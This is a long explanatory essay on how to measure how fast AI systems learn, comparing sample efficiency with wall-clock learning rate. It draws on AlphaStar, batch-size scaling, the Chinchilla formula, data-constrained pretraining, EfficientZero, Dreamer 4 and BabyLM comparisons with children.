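Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, whereas titotal mainly denies that the frames would make it probable. An ideal reasoner considers every theory before it sees anything, so thinking of one is no achievement. The theory deserves serious consideration only if its probability is reasonably high. If it takes 100 more bits to state than a rival that predicts the same frames, it starts out 2^100 times less likely, and the frames can't change that ratio. So titotal has the better argument on this point. Yudkowsky is still right that people extract far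 less from their data than they could in principle, but a better reasoner would also need observations on which the competing theories disagree.

### Doing something for the first time

In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay on how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be, Byrnes argued that talk of sample efficiency is often misleading because people often do things that nobody has done before. When someone succeeds at a task with no earlier examples, the number of samples is zero, and Byrnes asked what efficiency could mean in that case.

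Another participant answered that we can still compare roughly how well people and AI systems learn from the same data, including what they pick up on the job. He conceded that the comparison is meaningless if people do the task without learning anything, and that learning isn't clearly distinct from other kinds of thinking.

This answer keeps the term useful for most practical purposes but narrows its meaning. Before Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in 1967, he had operated on many human hearts and practised transplants on dogs. He therefore had no examples if the task is transplanting a human heart, but many if the task is heart surgery. When a task has no close relatives, we can't learn anything by counting examples and have to judge instead how well someone reasons from what they already know.

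## Learning measured against the clock

A count of examples leaves out how long they take to arrive. A simple identity links the two:

capability gained per hour = capability gained per example × examples per hour

The left side is the wall-clock learning rate. The right side contains the slope of the learning curve against examples, which reflects sample efficiency, and the experience rate. These two can change in opposite directions, as they did for Thurstone's typists, who for a while gained less from each page but more each week.

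To compare two learners over a whole course of training, it is easier to work with the time each needs to reach a chosen level. A learner that needs N examples and takes in r of them per hour needs N / r hours. An AI system therefore gets there before a person if

N(AI) / r(AI) < N(person) / r(person)

which we can rearrange as

N(AI) / N(person) < r(AI) / r(person)

The left side is now the AI system's disadvantage in sample efficiency, and the right side is its advantage in experience rate. The system learns faster whenever the advantage is larger, and dividing the right side by the left gives how many times faster. Learner A from the first section needs 100 times as many examples as learner B but takes them in 1,000 times as fast, so it finishes in a tenth of the time. This assumes that the examples never run out.

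### AlphaStar

The best-known example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players each build a base and command up to hundreds of units in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program learned. It first imitated 971,000 recorded human games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. Twelve versions then trained for 44 days by playing one another and saved copies of earlier versions. The program ranked above 99.5% of players after 27 days and above 99.8% after 44 days.

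Vinyals and colleagues don't report how much play this amounted to, but Knoche works it out from their description of the hardware:

1. Each of the 12 versions had a learner, the part of the system that updates the parameters, which processed about 50,000 steps a second. A step is one observation and one action.
2. The learner used every step twice, so about 25,000 of these were new.
3. A step covered about 0.37 seconds of play, so each learner took in roughly 9,200 seconds of play every second.
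4. Twelve learners running for 44 days would take in about 13,300 years of play.

Another forum post gives 60,000 years without showing a calculation. The number may come from an earlier version of AlphaStar, which trained for 14 days. According to HEXUS, each agent in that version played for up to 200 years, and 300 agents with 200 years each would make 60,000. But Vinyals said in an online discussion that 200 years was the maximum for any agent, so multiplying it by the number of agents gives too high a total. Many agents were also saved copies of others, so counting each copy's full history would count the same games several times. PC Gamer repeats the figure of up to 200 years for the 44-day version, but the processing speeds in the paper imply about 1,100 years for each of the 12 learners.

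For comparison, assume a human professional needs 10,000 hours of practice over five years to reach a similar standard.

| | AlphaStar | Professional (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 13,300 years, or 116.5 million hours | 10,000 hours |
| Time taken | 44 days | 5 years |
| Hours of play per hour of real time | about 110,000 | 0.23 |

AlphaStar used about 11,650 times as much practice as the professional and finished in about 1/41 of the time. It accumulated experience about 480,000 times as fast, which more than made up for its poor sample efficiency.

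AlphaStar took less time than the professional whichever estimate of its practice is right. If it played for 60,000 years, it used more than 52,000 times as much practice but finished in a 41st of the time. Different assumptions about the person change both ratios. Someone who reached the same level with 5,000 hours of practice over two years would have used about a 23,000th of AlphaStar's practice, by the lower estimate, and taken 17 times as long.

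The comparison favours AlphaStar on time, because the 44 days leave out the imitation stage and all the work of designing the system. DeepMind had presented StarCraft II as a research challenge in 2017, so counting from then gives about two years. The comparison disadvantages AlphaStar on practice, because the 13,300 years cover all three of the game's "races", the factions a player can choose from, whereas professionals usually specialise in one. A third of the total is still about 3,900 times the assumed professional's practice.

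Other game-playing programs also needed far more practice than a person but finished sooner. OpenAI Five played its 45,000 years of Dota 2 in about ten months. That was about 39,000 times the practice of the same assumed professional, in a sixth of the time. DeepMind's AlphaZero played the 40 million chess games that Byrnes mentions in about nine hours, using some 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. A person who played 20 games a day would take almost 5,500 years to play that many.

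### What sets the experience rate

In a simulated world, the experience rate is the number of copies practising multiplied by the speed of the simulation and the share of the day spent practising. The assumed professional is one player who practises at normal speed for five and a half hours a day, or 23% of the time. AlphaStar ran 16,000 matches at once for each of its 12 learners, or 192,000 in all, around the clock.

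If the learners used all the play from those matches, each match ran at only about 58% of the game's normal speed, so a single copy would have practised more slowly than a person does during a session. AlphaStar's advantage therefore came from running many copies without breaks.

Running many copies of a program at once costs money. The Register (2019) calculated that renting AlphaStar's 384 specialised chips for 44 days at Google's list price would have cost $3,244,032. The matches also needed about 1,800 ordinary processors. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow AlphaStar's approach with much less hardware, which generated experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. At that rate, producing as much play as AlphaStar had would take nearly nine years, longer than the five years assumed for the professional. The smaller project trained for only one of the game's three races, but even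 a third of AlphaStar's play would have taken it almost three years. The same learning method can therefore take a program more or less time than a person needs, depending on how many computers its developer can afford.

### Limits on learning in parallel

Extra copies of a learner help only with practice that can happen at the same time. If the learner must see the result of one experiment before designing the next, and each experiment takes a month, 12 rounds take a year however many copies there are.

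Copies that practise together also can't benefit from one another's mistakes until they share what they have learned. The copies of AlphaStar playing matches fetched new parameters every ten seconds, so the learner was partly learning from games played by a slightly older version of itself. Vinyals and colleagues combined three methods to cope with this mismatch. In a simplified test, a version with only one of the methods won 49% of its games on average, and a version with all three won 82%.

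Even when all the examples are up to date, adding more of them eventually stops saving time. A neural network usually learns from a batch of examples at once. Each example leads to a slightly different change to the parameters, and the training program averages these changes before updating the network. Chance has a large effect on the average when the batch is small, so a larger batch gives a more reliable update, but once the average is reliable, further examples hardly change it.

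In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this trade-off:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates needed to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the number of examples processed in those updates. S_min is the number of updates needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of both updates and examples.

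Suppose S_min is 1,000 and E_min is a million, so the critical batch size is 1,000. Suppose also that the developer adds enough hardware for every update to take one second, whatever the batch size.

| Examples per update | Updates | Total examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 33 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million | 18 minutes |
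| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million | 17 minutes |

Increasing the number of examples per update from 100 to 1,000 saves two and a half hours and nearly doubles the total number of examples used. Increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 saves only a minute and a half and multiplies the total by nine.

The two factors in the identity are therefore not independent. Well beyond the critical batch size, a system that takes in examples ten times as fast learns only slightly more than a tenth as much from each one. This also complicates comparisons with people, because a developer may accept poor sample efficiency in order to finish sooner. AlphaStar, for example, might have needed less than 13,300 years of play if it had trained with fewer copies over more than 44 days.

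The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found that it tends to grow as a program improves, in tasks ranging from recognising handwritten digits to playing Dota 2. In 2024 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues reported that in language model pretraining, the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data and much less with the size of the model. Developers with more data can therefore efficiently use more chips at once, so this limit has risen as training runs have grown.

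### Fast thinking and fast learning

How fast a system thinks is separate from how fast it learns. A chess program with fixed parameters might choose each move in a millisecond, far faster than any person, and be no better after a million games, so its wall-clock learning rate is zero.

Arguments about AlphaStar have often concerned its speed of play. An earlier version beat two professionals in December 2018. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) recounts that many observers complained it had won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human. If they were right, the victory was weak evidence of good strategy. In either case, it doesn't show how long the program took to learn the game.

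DeepMind limited the later version to 22 actions in any five seconds. In a simplified experiment with the same amount of training, removing the limit lowered the program's rating from 1,540 to 1,392. A player rated that much lower than an opponent normally wins about 30% of their games. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster program may have spent more of its practice on fine control of its units and less on learning varied strategies, in which case acting faster made it learn less from each game.

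Faster thinking speeds up learning when thinking time limits how much a learner can practice. If a program needs an hour to choose each move, halving that time lets it play almost twice as many games. But if each trial is a month-long experiment, a system that plans the next one in a second gains little over a person who takes a day.

### Time as a measure of insight

Some researchers want to make time central to how we measure intelligence. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks where a program can check any proposed answer, such as proving a theorem with proof-checking software. A system with unlimited time could find a proof without knowing any mathematics, by trying every possible proof in turn, so we can't tell what it has learned from whether it eventually succeeds. In their view, learning helps by shortening the search.

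Suppose a safe has a 20-bit code, which allows about a million combinations. If experience with similar safes supplies ten of the bits, only 1,024 combinations remain, and the search is 1,024 times as fast. Achille and Soatto derive a general version of this result:

log2(speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, D is the training data, and I(h : D) is the number of bits by which the data shortens the shortest description of the solution. Each of these bits halves the search time.

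The same formula implies that a system with more computing power needs to learn less. Suppose an untrained system would need 2^40 steps to solve a task. If it is allowed only 2^20, it has to learn 20 bits from its data. With 2^30 steps it needs 10 bits, and with 2^40 it needs none. Achille and Soatto call this last case the savant regime, in which a system gets perfect results by brute force, without insight. They argue that graphs showing accuracy rising with model size can therefore mislead, and that intelligence is better measured by success per unit of time or compute. They also recommend penalising models during training for taking longer to reach an answer.

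The argument shows that a large model could succeed after learning less. It doesn't show that training will make a model learn less, so how likely real models are to end up in the savant regime remains open. Soatto claims in *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time* that AI models become less insightful as they grow, but the paper calls this only a possible failure mode. Its graph of the effect illustrates the theory and isn't based on measurements of real models.

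Brute force also quickly becomes impractical as problems get harder. Each missing bit doubles the search, so a thousand times as much hardware makes up for only about ten bits. If 100 bits of a solution are missing, a machine trying 10^18 possibilities a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A system that solves such a problem must have learned something or had the knowledge built in.

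The time-based view has more trouble with a system that is fast only because it has more hardware. If one of two identical copies of a trained model runs on 1,024 times as many chips, and the search divides up perfectly, that copy solves a new task 1,024 times as fast. Applying the formula to clock time would give the faster copy ten extra bits of learning, even though both copies have the same parameters. Clock time therefore can't show what a system has learned unless the hardware is the same.

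The paper's own measure passes this test because it counts steps instead of hours. Achille and Soatto define this measure, "proper time," as the number of steps on a path to the solution divided by the probability that the system takes that path. A system that guesses the first ten bits of the safe's code has 1,024 times fewer combinations left to try, but its guess is right only once in 1,024 times, so its proper time stays the same. Spreading the search over more chips doesn't change it either, because proper time reflects the total work the search requires.

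But proper time measures how much useful information a system has, regardless of how many examples or hours the system needed to acquire that information. Learners A and B would get the same proper time if they ended up with the same knowledge, so it doesn't measure learning speed in either sense needed here. It is better described as a measure of capability that accounts for the work involved, similar to Yudkowsky's idea of dividing results by resources.

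Measuring learning by speed-up also has a problem that Chollet raised about skill. A prompt that contains the whole solution gives the largest possible speed-up, so a fast answer is evidence of insight only if the task is new to the system. Narrow rules can also produce quick answers. Achille and Soatto point out that an animal may do better to memorise how fast a feather falls than to calculate it from the laws of physics, which would take too long. However, the memorised rule would be wrong in a vacuum.

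Learning time still matters when the environment keeps changing. Soatto counts the inability to adapt to the speed of the environment as a sign of lacking intelligence, however one defines it, and adds that the right time scale may be milliseconds for automated trading and centuries for scientific discovery. AlphaStar faced a mild form of this problem. A few weeks before its final tests, StarCraft II's publisher changed the set of maps used in ranked games. Vinyals and colleagues didn't retrain the program, and let it play only on the four of the seven current maps that it had already trained on. If the maps changed every month and each new set took 44 days to learn, AlphaStar would never catch up, even though 44 days is far less than a professional's five years.

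## How far computation can replace data

AlphaStar could generate as many games as its hardware allowed. When examples are limited, developers can use extra computation to learn more from each one. They can train on the same data again, build a larger model, have a model write new training text, or let a program practise inside its own model of the task. They have a growing reason to do so. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

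### Repeating the same text

Researchers usually judge pretraining by the model's loss on text it has never seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A loss of 3.75 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 2.4%, and a loss of 3.17 means about 4.2%, so lower is better.

One pass over the training data is an epoch. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models on limited amounts of text for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Up to four epochs worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text, but the benefit of further epochs shrank. They described this with a formula:

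effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original data, 40 epochs are worth about 15 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4 times. Going from 40 epochs to 400 takes ten times the compute and adds only about 8% to the effective data.

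Even that is too optimistic for ordinary training. When Kim and Kotha's team trained a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, its loss on new text fell at first and then rose. The model was overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. The formula can't describe this rise. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

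### The Chinchilla formula

Larger models usually need less data to reach the same loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
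- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data.
- A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with fixed compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. The compute-optimal choice is the one with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommended balance by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

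The formula also shows how much data a developer could save by starting from a compute-optimal model and adding parameters without limit:

1. Call the size term a and the data term b. At the compute-optimal point, α × a = β × b, so a is β/α times b.
2. With infinitely many parameters, a falls to zero. The loss stays the same if b grows to the old a + b, which is (1 + β/α) times its old value.
3. Since b is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

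With the original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the factor is 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, with both exponents equal to 0.3527, which also gives 7.1. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the limit at roughly ten.

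Most of this saving comes early. The table uses the corrected constants and starts from a compute-optimal model.

| Parameters multiplied by | Data needed for the same loss | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 19% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| Infinity | 14% | Infinity |

Doubling the model's size reduces the data needed by 43% and takes 15% more compute, which is worthwhile if data is expensive. Going from 100 to 1,000 times the original size takes more than eight times as much compute and saves only another 3% of the original data.

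The limit is higher for models that are small relative to their training data. LLaMA-3 8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), or about 1,875 per parameter. Developers train small models on this much data because small models are cheaper to run. Most of such a model's avoidable loss comes from its small size, so by the formula an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/80 of the data under the original constants, or 1/170 under the corrected ones. Patel uses his tenfold limit to argue that brain size can't explain why people need thousands to millions of times less data than AI systems. A 170-fold limit would weaken that argument but still leave most of the gap unexplained.

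### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds the size term and the data term separately, so a shortage of data raises the loss by the same amount however large the model is. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative formula in which the two interact, and this alternative predicts losses more accurately than the Chinchilla formula in most comparisons. The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the model is trained on each token only once and that developers keep the same training method. A better method could change the constants and therefore the limit.

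The experiments covered models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, so infinite size is also very far from the evidence. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to training runs that used little compute and tested it on runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs in which the models had very few tokens for their size, under 0.4 per parameter. Some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar compute. An infinitely large model trained on a finite amount of text would have even fewer tokens per parameter, so the calculation relies on the formula where it fitted worst.

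The formula is more trustworthy for its original purpose, which was to balance model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and found that its advice on this balance held up. The factors of 7.1 and 8.5 are best read as estimates for ordinary training on fresh text, and they don't limit what other learning methods could achieve.

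Reducing the data needed to reach a given loss may also not reduce the data needed to reach a given capability. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It predicted text better in every category of one large test collection. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, but it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

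Loss gives every token equal weight, but success at a task may depend on only a few of them. Suppose one token in every thousand is the decisive step in a calculation, and a model's probability of getting that token right rises from 50% to 99%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0007. Predicting commas better could lower the loss by the same amount without making the model better at mathematics.

### Fixed data and unlimited compute

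Kim and Kotha's team asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Their baseline was the usual approach of repeating the data and enlarging the model, with the best settings they could find. Extra parameters soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages a model from memorising its data. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models kept improving. They also tried ensembling, in which a developer trains several models separately and combines their predictions. The table shows how many times as much data the baseline would have needed to match each result.

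| Method | Data the baseline would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Trained model |
| The same method with infinitely many parameters | 2.29 times | Extrapolation |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models combined | 3.75 times | Trained models |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models combined | 5.17 times | Extrapolation |

These gains require a lot of computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 calculations in total. The same compute could train a compute-optimal model with about a billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, roughly 100 times as much text. Ensembling on this scale therefore makes sense only when more text is unavailable or very expensive.

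The finished system can be smaller than the ensemble. The team combined eight models of 300 million parameters each, had them generate text, and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original data. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The improvements in loss carried over to three tests of science and common-sense questions, on which the best ensemble beat the best baseline model by about nine percentage points on average.

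The largest reported saving in data came from mathematics. The team further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The team calls this a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But the 73-billion-token run used settings from earlier work, while the team tuned the settings for its own runs. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the gain came from better tuning.

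Research on training with a fixed amount of data has increased in 2026. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark called slowrun, which gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens and practically unlimited compute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports a loss more than 0.15 lower than an earlier method for limited data, which means the model gives the right token about 16% more probability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula to repeated and paraphrased text and identifies three regimes, in which compute, data or model size limits further progress.

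*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best possible result from a fixed set of text can require an impractical number of successive updates, so a developer can run out of time even with enough compute. The paper therefore treats chips and time as separate resources. A developer with a deadline has to choose the number of repeats and the batch size together, and may have to accept a worse model.

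All these experiments are small compared with the training of leading models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* used up to 3 billion different tokens and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kotha's team predicts that its savings will persist with more data, because the fitted curves for the different methods fall at nearly the same rate. But the team has tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and leading models train on about 10,000 times as many.

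### Text written by a model

Instead of rereading a text, a model can learn from new text based on it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, used connections between documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements its method. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find pairs of documents on similar subjects in the training data.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
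3. Use that model to write a large number of new documents, and train on these together with the originals.

The model that writes the synthetic documents often takes a document's central idea and presents it from another angle or in another genre. In the largest test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens but had only 50 billion different tokens of real text. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained one model on the same 50 billion tokens repeated 20 times, and another that had access to 20 times as much real text. Training with synthetic documents worked better than repetition, and across their experiments it produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that the additional real text gave. Accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line with data, so this doesn't mean the synthetic documents were worth 60% of that text.

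Rewriting can make information easier to learn, but it can't reveal facts that were absent from the original data. If no document reports whether a drug works, a thousand rewritten documents won't show whether it does. Rewriting may also add errors, and other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when they train on generated text. Kim and Kotha's team avoided this deterioration by mixing in the real text. In one experiment, a model trained on the output of another model of the same size outperformed that model.

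Many developers have a stronger model, the teacher, write training text for the new model, the student. Yang and colleagues cite a report that such text can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but say that the student's gains soon level off near the teacher's ability. The student also benefits indirectly from all of the teacher's training data. If the teacher trained on ten trillion tokens and the student needs only a billion, it doesn't follow that a billion tokens are enough to learn the same things from scratch.

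Some useful synthetic data contains no facts about the world. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), models first learned to predict patterns on a grid, each changing by its own random rule. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, they learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as models without this earlier training. They also did better than models that started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The patterns apparently gave the models a useful prior, the habit of working out a hidden rule and applying it.

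Reinforcement learning can go further when a program checks the answers, because a proof checker can confirm a solution no person has found.

### Two hours of Atari

A program that learns to act can generate its own practice. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model that predicts the results of its actions in a game. Before each move, it uses this model to search possible sequences of actions. It then trains itself to choose the actions that did best in the search. Its developers tested it on Atari 100k, which allows about two hours of real play per game.

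Researchers score each game so that 0 means random play and 1 means the human tester's score. EfficientZero had a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09 across 26 games. The comparison is fairer than most because the human testers had also practised each game for only about two hours, as the explainer *EfficientZero* points out. But the testers had a lifetime of experience with objects and space, whereas the program started with no prior knowledge.

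*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the method to continuous movements such as those of a robot arm. It also uses its improved model to learn more from recordings of earlier play. Its Atari mean was 2.43 and its median 1.29, but it beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. On Asterix, it scored about 62,000 to the human tester's 8,500, which alone adds nearly 0.3 to the mean. On Private Eye, it scored 100 to the human's roughly 70,000.

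EfficientZero V2 did worst on games that require long exploration before any reward appears. It can't practise for a reward in simulation until its model has learned to predict that reward. A person who sees a detective and a clue can guess what to do before scoring a point. The results therefore show high sample efficiency on games with frequent rewards, but they don't support a general claim that the program learns from less data than people.

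A program can also do well on this test without planning with a learned model. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reported superhuman results from a program that estimates the value of each action directly. The results came largely from a bigger neural network, together with other changes that helped it use its limited data efficiently.

In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero and how much the Atari test shows about intelligence. Yudkowsky took the program as a sign that AI can advance in sudden jumps. The writer Gwern had estimated that the best comparable earlier method would need about four times as much play to match it. Christiano thought the true factor was probably higher but wasn't very surprised, because few people had worked on the problem. He added that doing well after two hours of play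 depends largely on learning to see the game, and is "totally unrelated" to how people learn it quickly. This limits what the test can show about human-like learning, but a program that has to learn to see from two hours of play still needs to use its data well.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

In 2025 Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap took imagined practice further with Dreamer 4, a program that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. A player must first gather materials and make a series of tools, which takes thousands of actions in the right order.

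Dreamer 4 started with 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing a video game. It learned to predict how the screen would change after each mouse movement or key press, which gave it a simulator of the game. It then practised inside the simulator by trial and reward, using labels in the recordings to learn which events earned a reward. It did much better than earlier programs that imitated people and used 100 times as much data.

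The simulator learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions, even though only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings showed which keys the player had pressed. This matters because ordinary video is much more plentiful than video with a record of every action.

The result is limited evidence of sample efficiency. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in under 1% of its attempts, and its 2,500 hours of recordings amount to more than a year of full-time play. They also gave it examples of what competent players do. The result does show that a program can improve by practising when new experience is unavailable, which would be valuable for a robot that might break itself or injure someone while learning.

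### Does imagined practice count?

Byrnes, who objected to leaving AlphaZero's self-play out of the count, made the same objection to EfficientZero. He imagines playing chess against a computer for 15 minutes, until he knows the rules, and then sitting in a chair for 8,000 years playing against himself in his head. If he were then good at chess, it would be technically correct but misleading to say that he learned it in 15 minutes.

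Gwern replied that "the goal is to win," and that if machines can improve through imagined games and people can't, there is no reason to discount that advantage. Another participant suggested comparing total cost. EfficientZero needed about seven hours on four graphics chips to learn each game. He estimated that this cost around $3.50, probably less than the cost of a person's time.

Byrnes answered that he hadn't meant to set up a contest. As with AlphaZero, he wanted to know how such a system learns. He and Gwern were therefore counting for different purposes, and both counts are worth reporting.

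Training time is another reason to report imagined practice. EfficientZero took seven hours of computing to learn from two hours of play, so a person who played for two hours would have finished first. AlphaStar's training, by contrast, took less time than a person would need to play the same number of games.

Byrnes's story also understates how much EfficientZero relies on the real game. As one reply pointed out, the program alternates between real and imagined play, so each new real game can correct its model. The player in the chair gets no such correction after the first 15 minutes. If nobody captured a pawn *en passant* in that time, a rare move with its own rule, he could practise for 8,000 years without discovering that the move exists.

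## The gap in data use between people and AI systems

A language model reads far more text in training than any person hears or reads in a lifetime. Patel estimated the difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he describes the difference as close to a million-fold.

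The figure of 200 million is about right for someone awake 16 hours a day for 18 years. But a million-fold difference would require 200 trillion training tokens, five times the largest figure Knoche lists for an openly released model.

| Training text | Tokens | Ratio to 200 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 1,500 |
| Low end of Patel's range | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
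| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| Needed for a million-fold difference | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel counts each word as one token, although many words are more than one. If words average one and a third tokens, every ratio in the table falls by a quarter. The human figure is also uncertain. Knoche cites recordings of young children that suggest they hear a few million words a year, which would mean tens of millions by age 12 rather than the 140 million that Patel's rate implies. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading probably take in far less language than hearing people. These corrections change the ratio by a factor of a few at most.

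A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure sample efficiency, which is how much data each learner needs to reach the same capability. A leading model can answer questions about medicine, law and programming that few 18-year-olds could. It is also much better than people at predicting the next token, the task it was trained on. Perhaps no amount of reading would bring a person up to its level at that task, and by that standard the model is the more efficient learner.

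The ratio also depends on how much text developers choose to use. It rose more than a hundredfold between GPT-3 and Llama 4 Scout, but this doesn't mean models became a hundred times worse at learning. Knoche points out that text has been plentiful, so developers have usually found it cheaper to add more text than to train models to learn more from each page.

### Training on a child's share of text

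A better test gives a model about as many words as a child hears and measures what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, does this by having entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can learn a language from under 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much and still do worse than people on many tests.

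One of the main tests is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best results. The top model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%.

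Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. GPT-BERT used twice as much text and did slightly worse. It also went over that text several times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Even so, this result does not suggest a 50,000-fold gap. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some contest models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on many thousands of times as much text. Most of that extra text was apparently unnecessary for learning basic grammar.

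The models do worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who moved the first would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Linguists have long argued that children hear too few such sentences to learn the rule from examples alone, and so must have inborn knowledge of grammar. In the experiments that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-2 models barely beat guessing on question formation, and increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

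This result may partly reflect the choice of model. GPT-2 scored 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while a model with a different design and training task scored 80% after 10 million. That model learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 predicts each word only from those before it. Changing the method can therefore raise the score more than training on ten times as much text, at least on this test.

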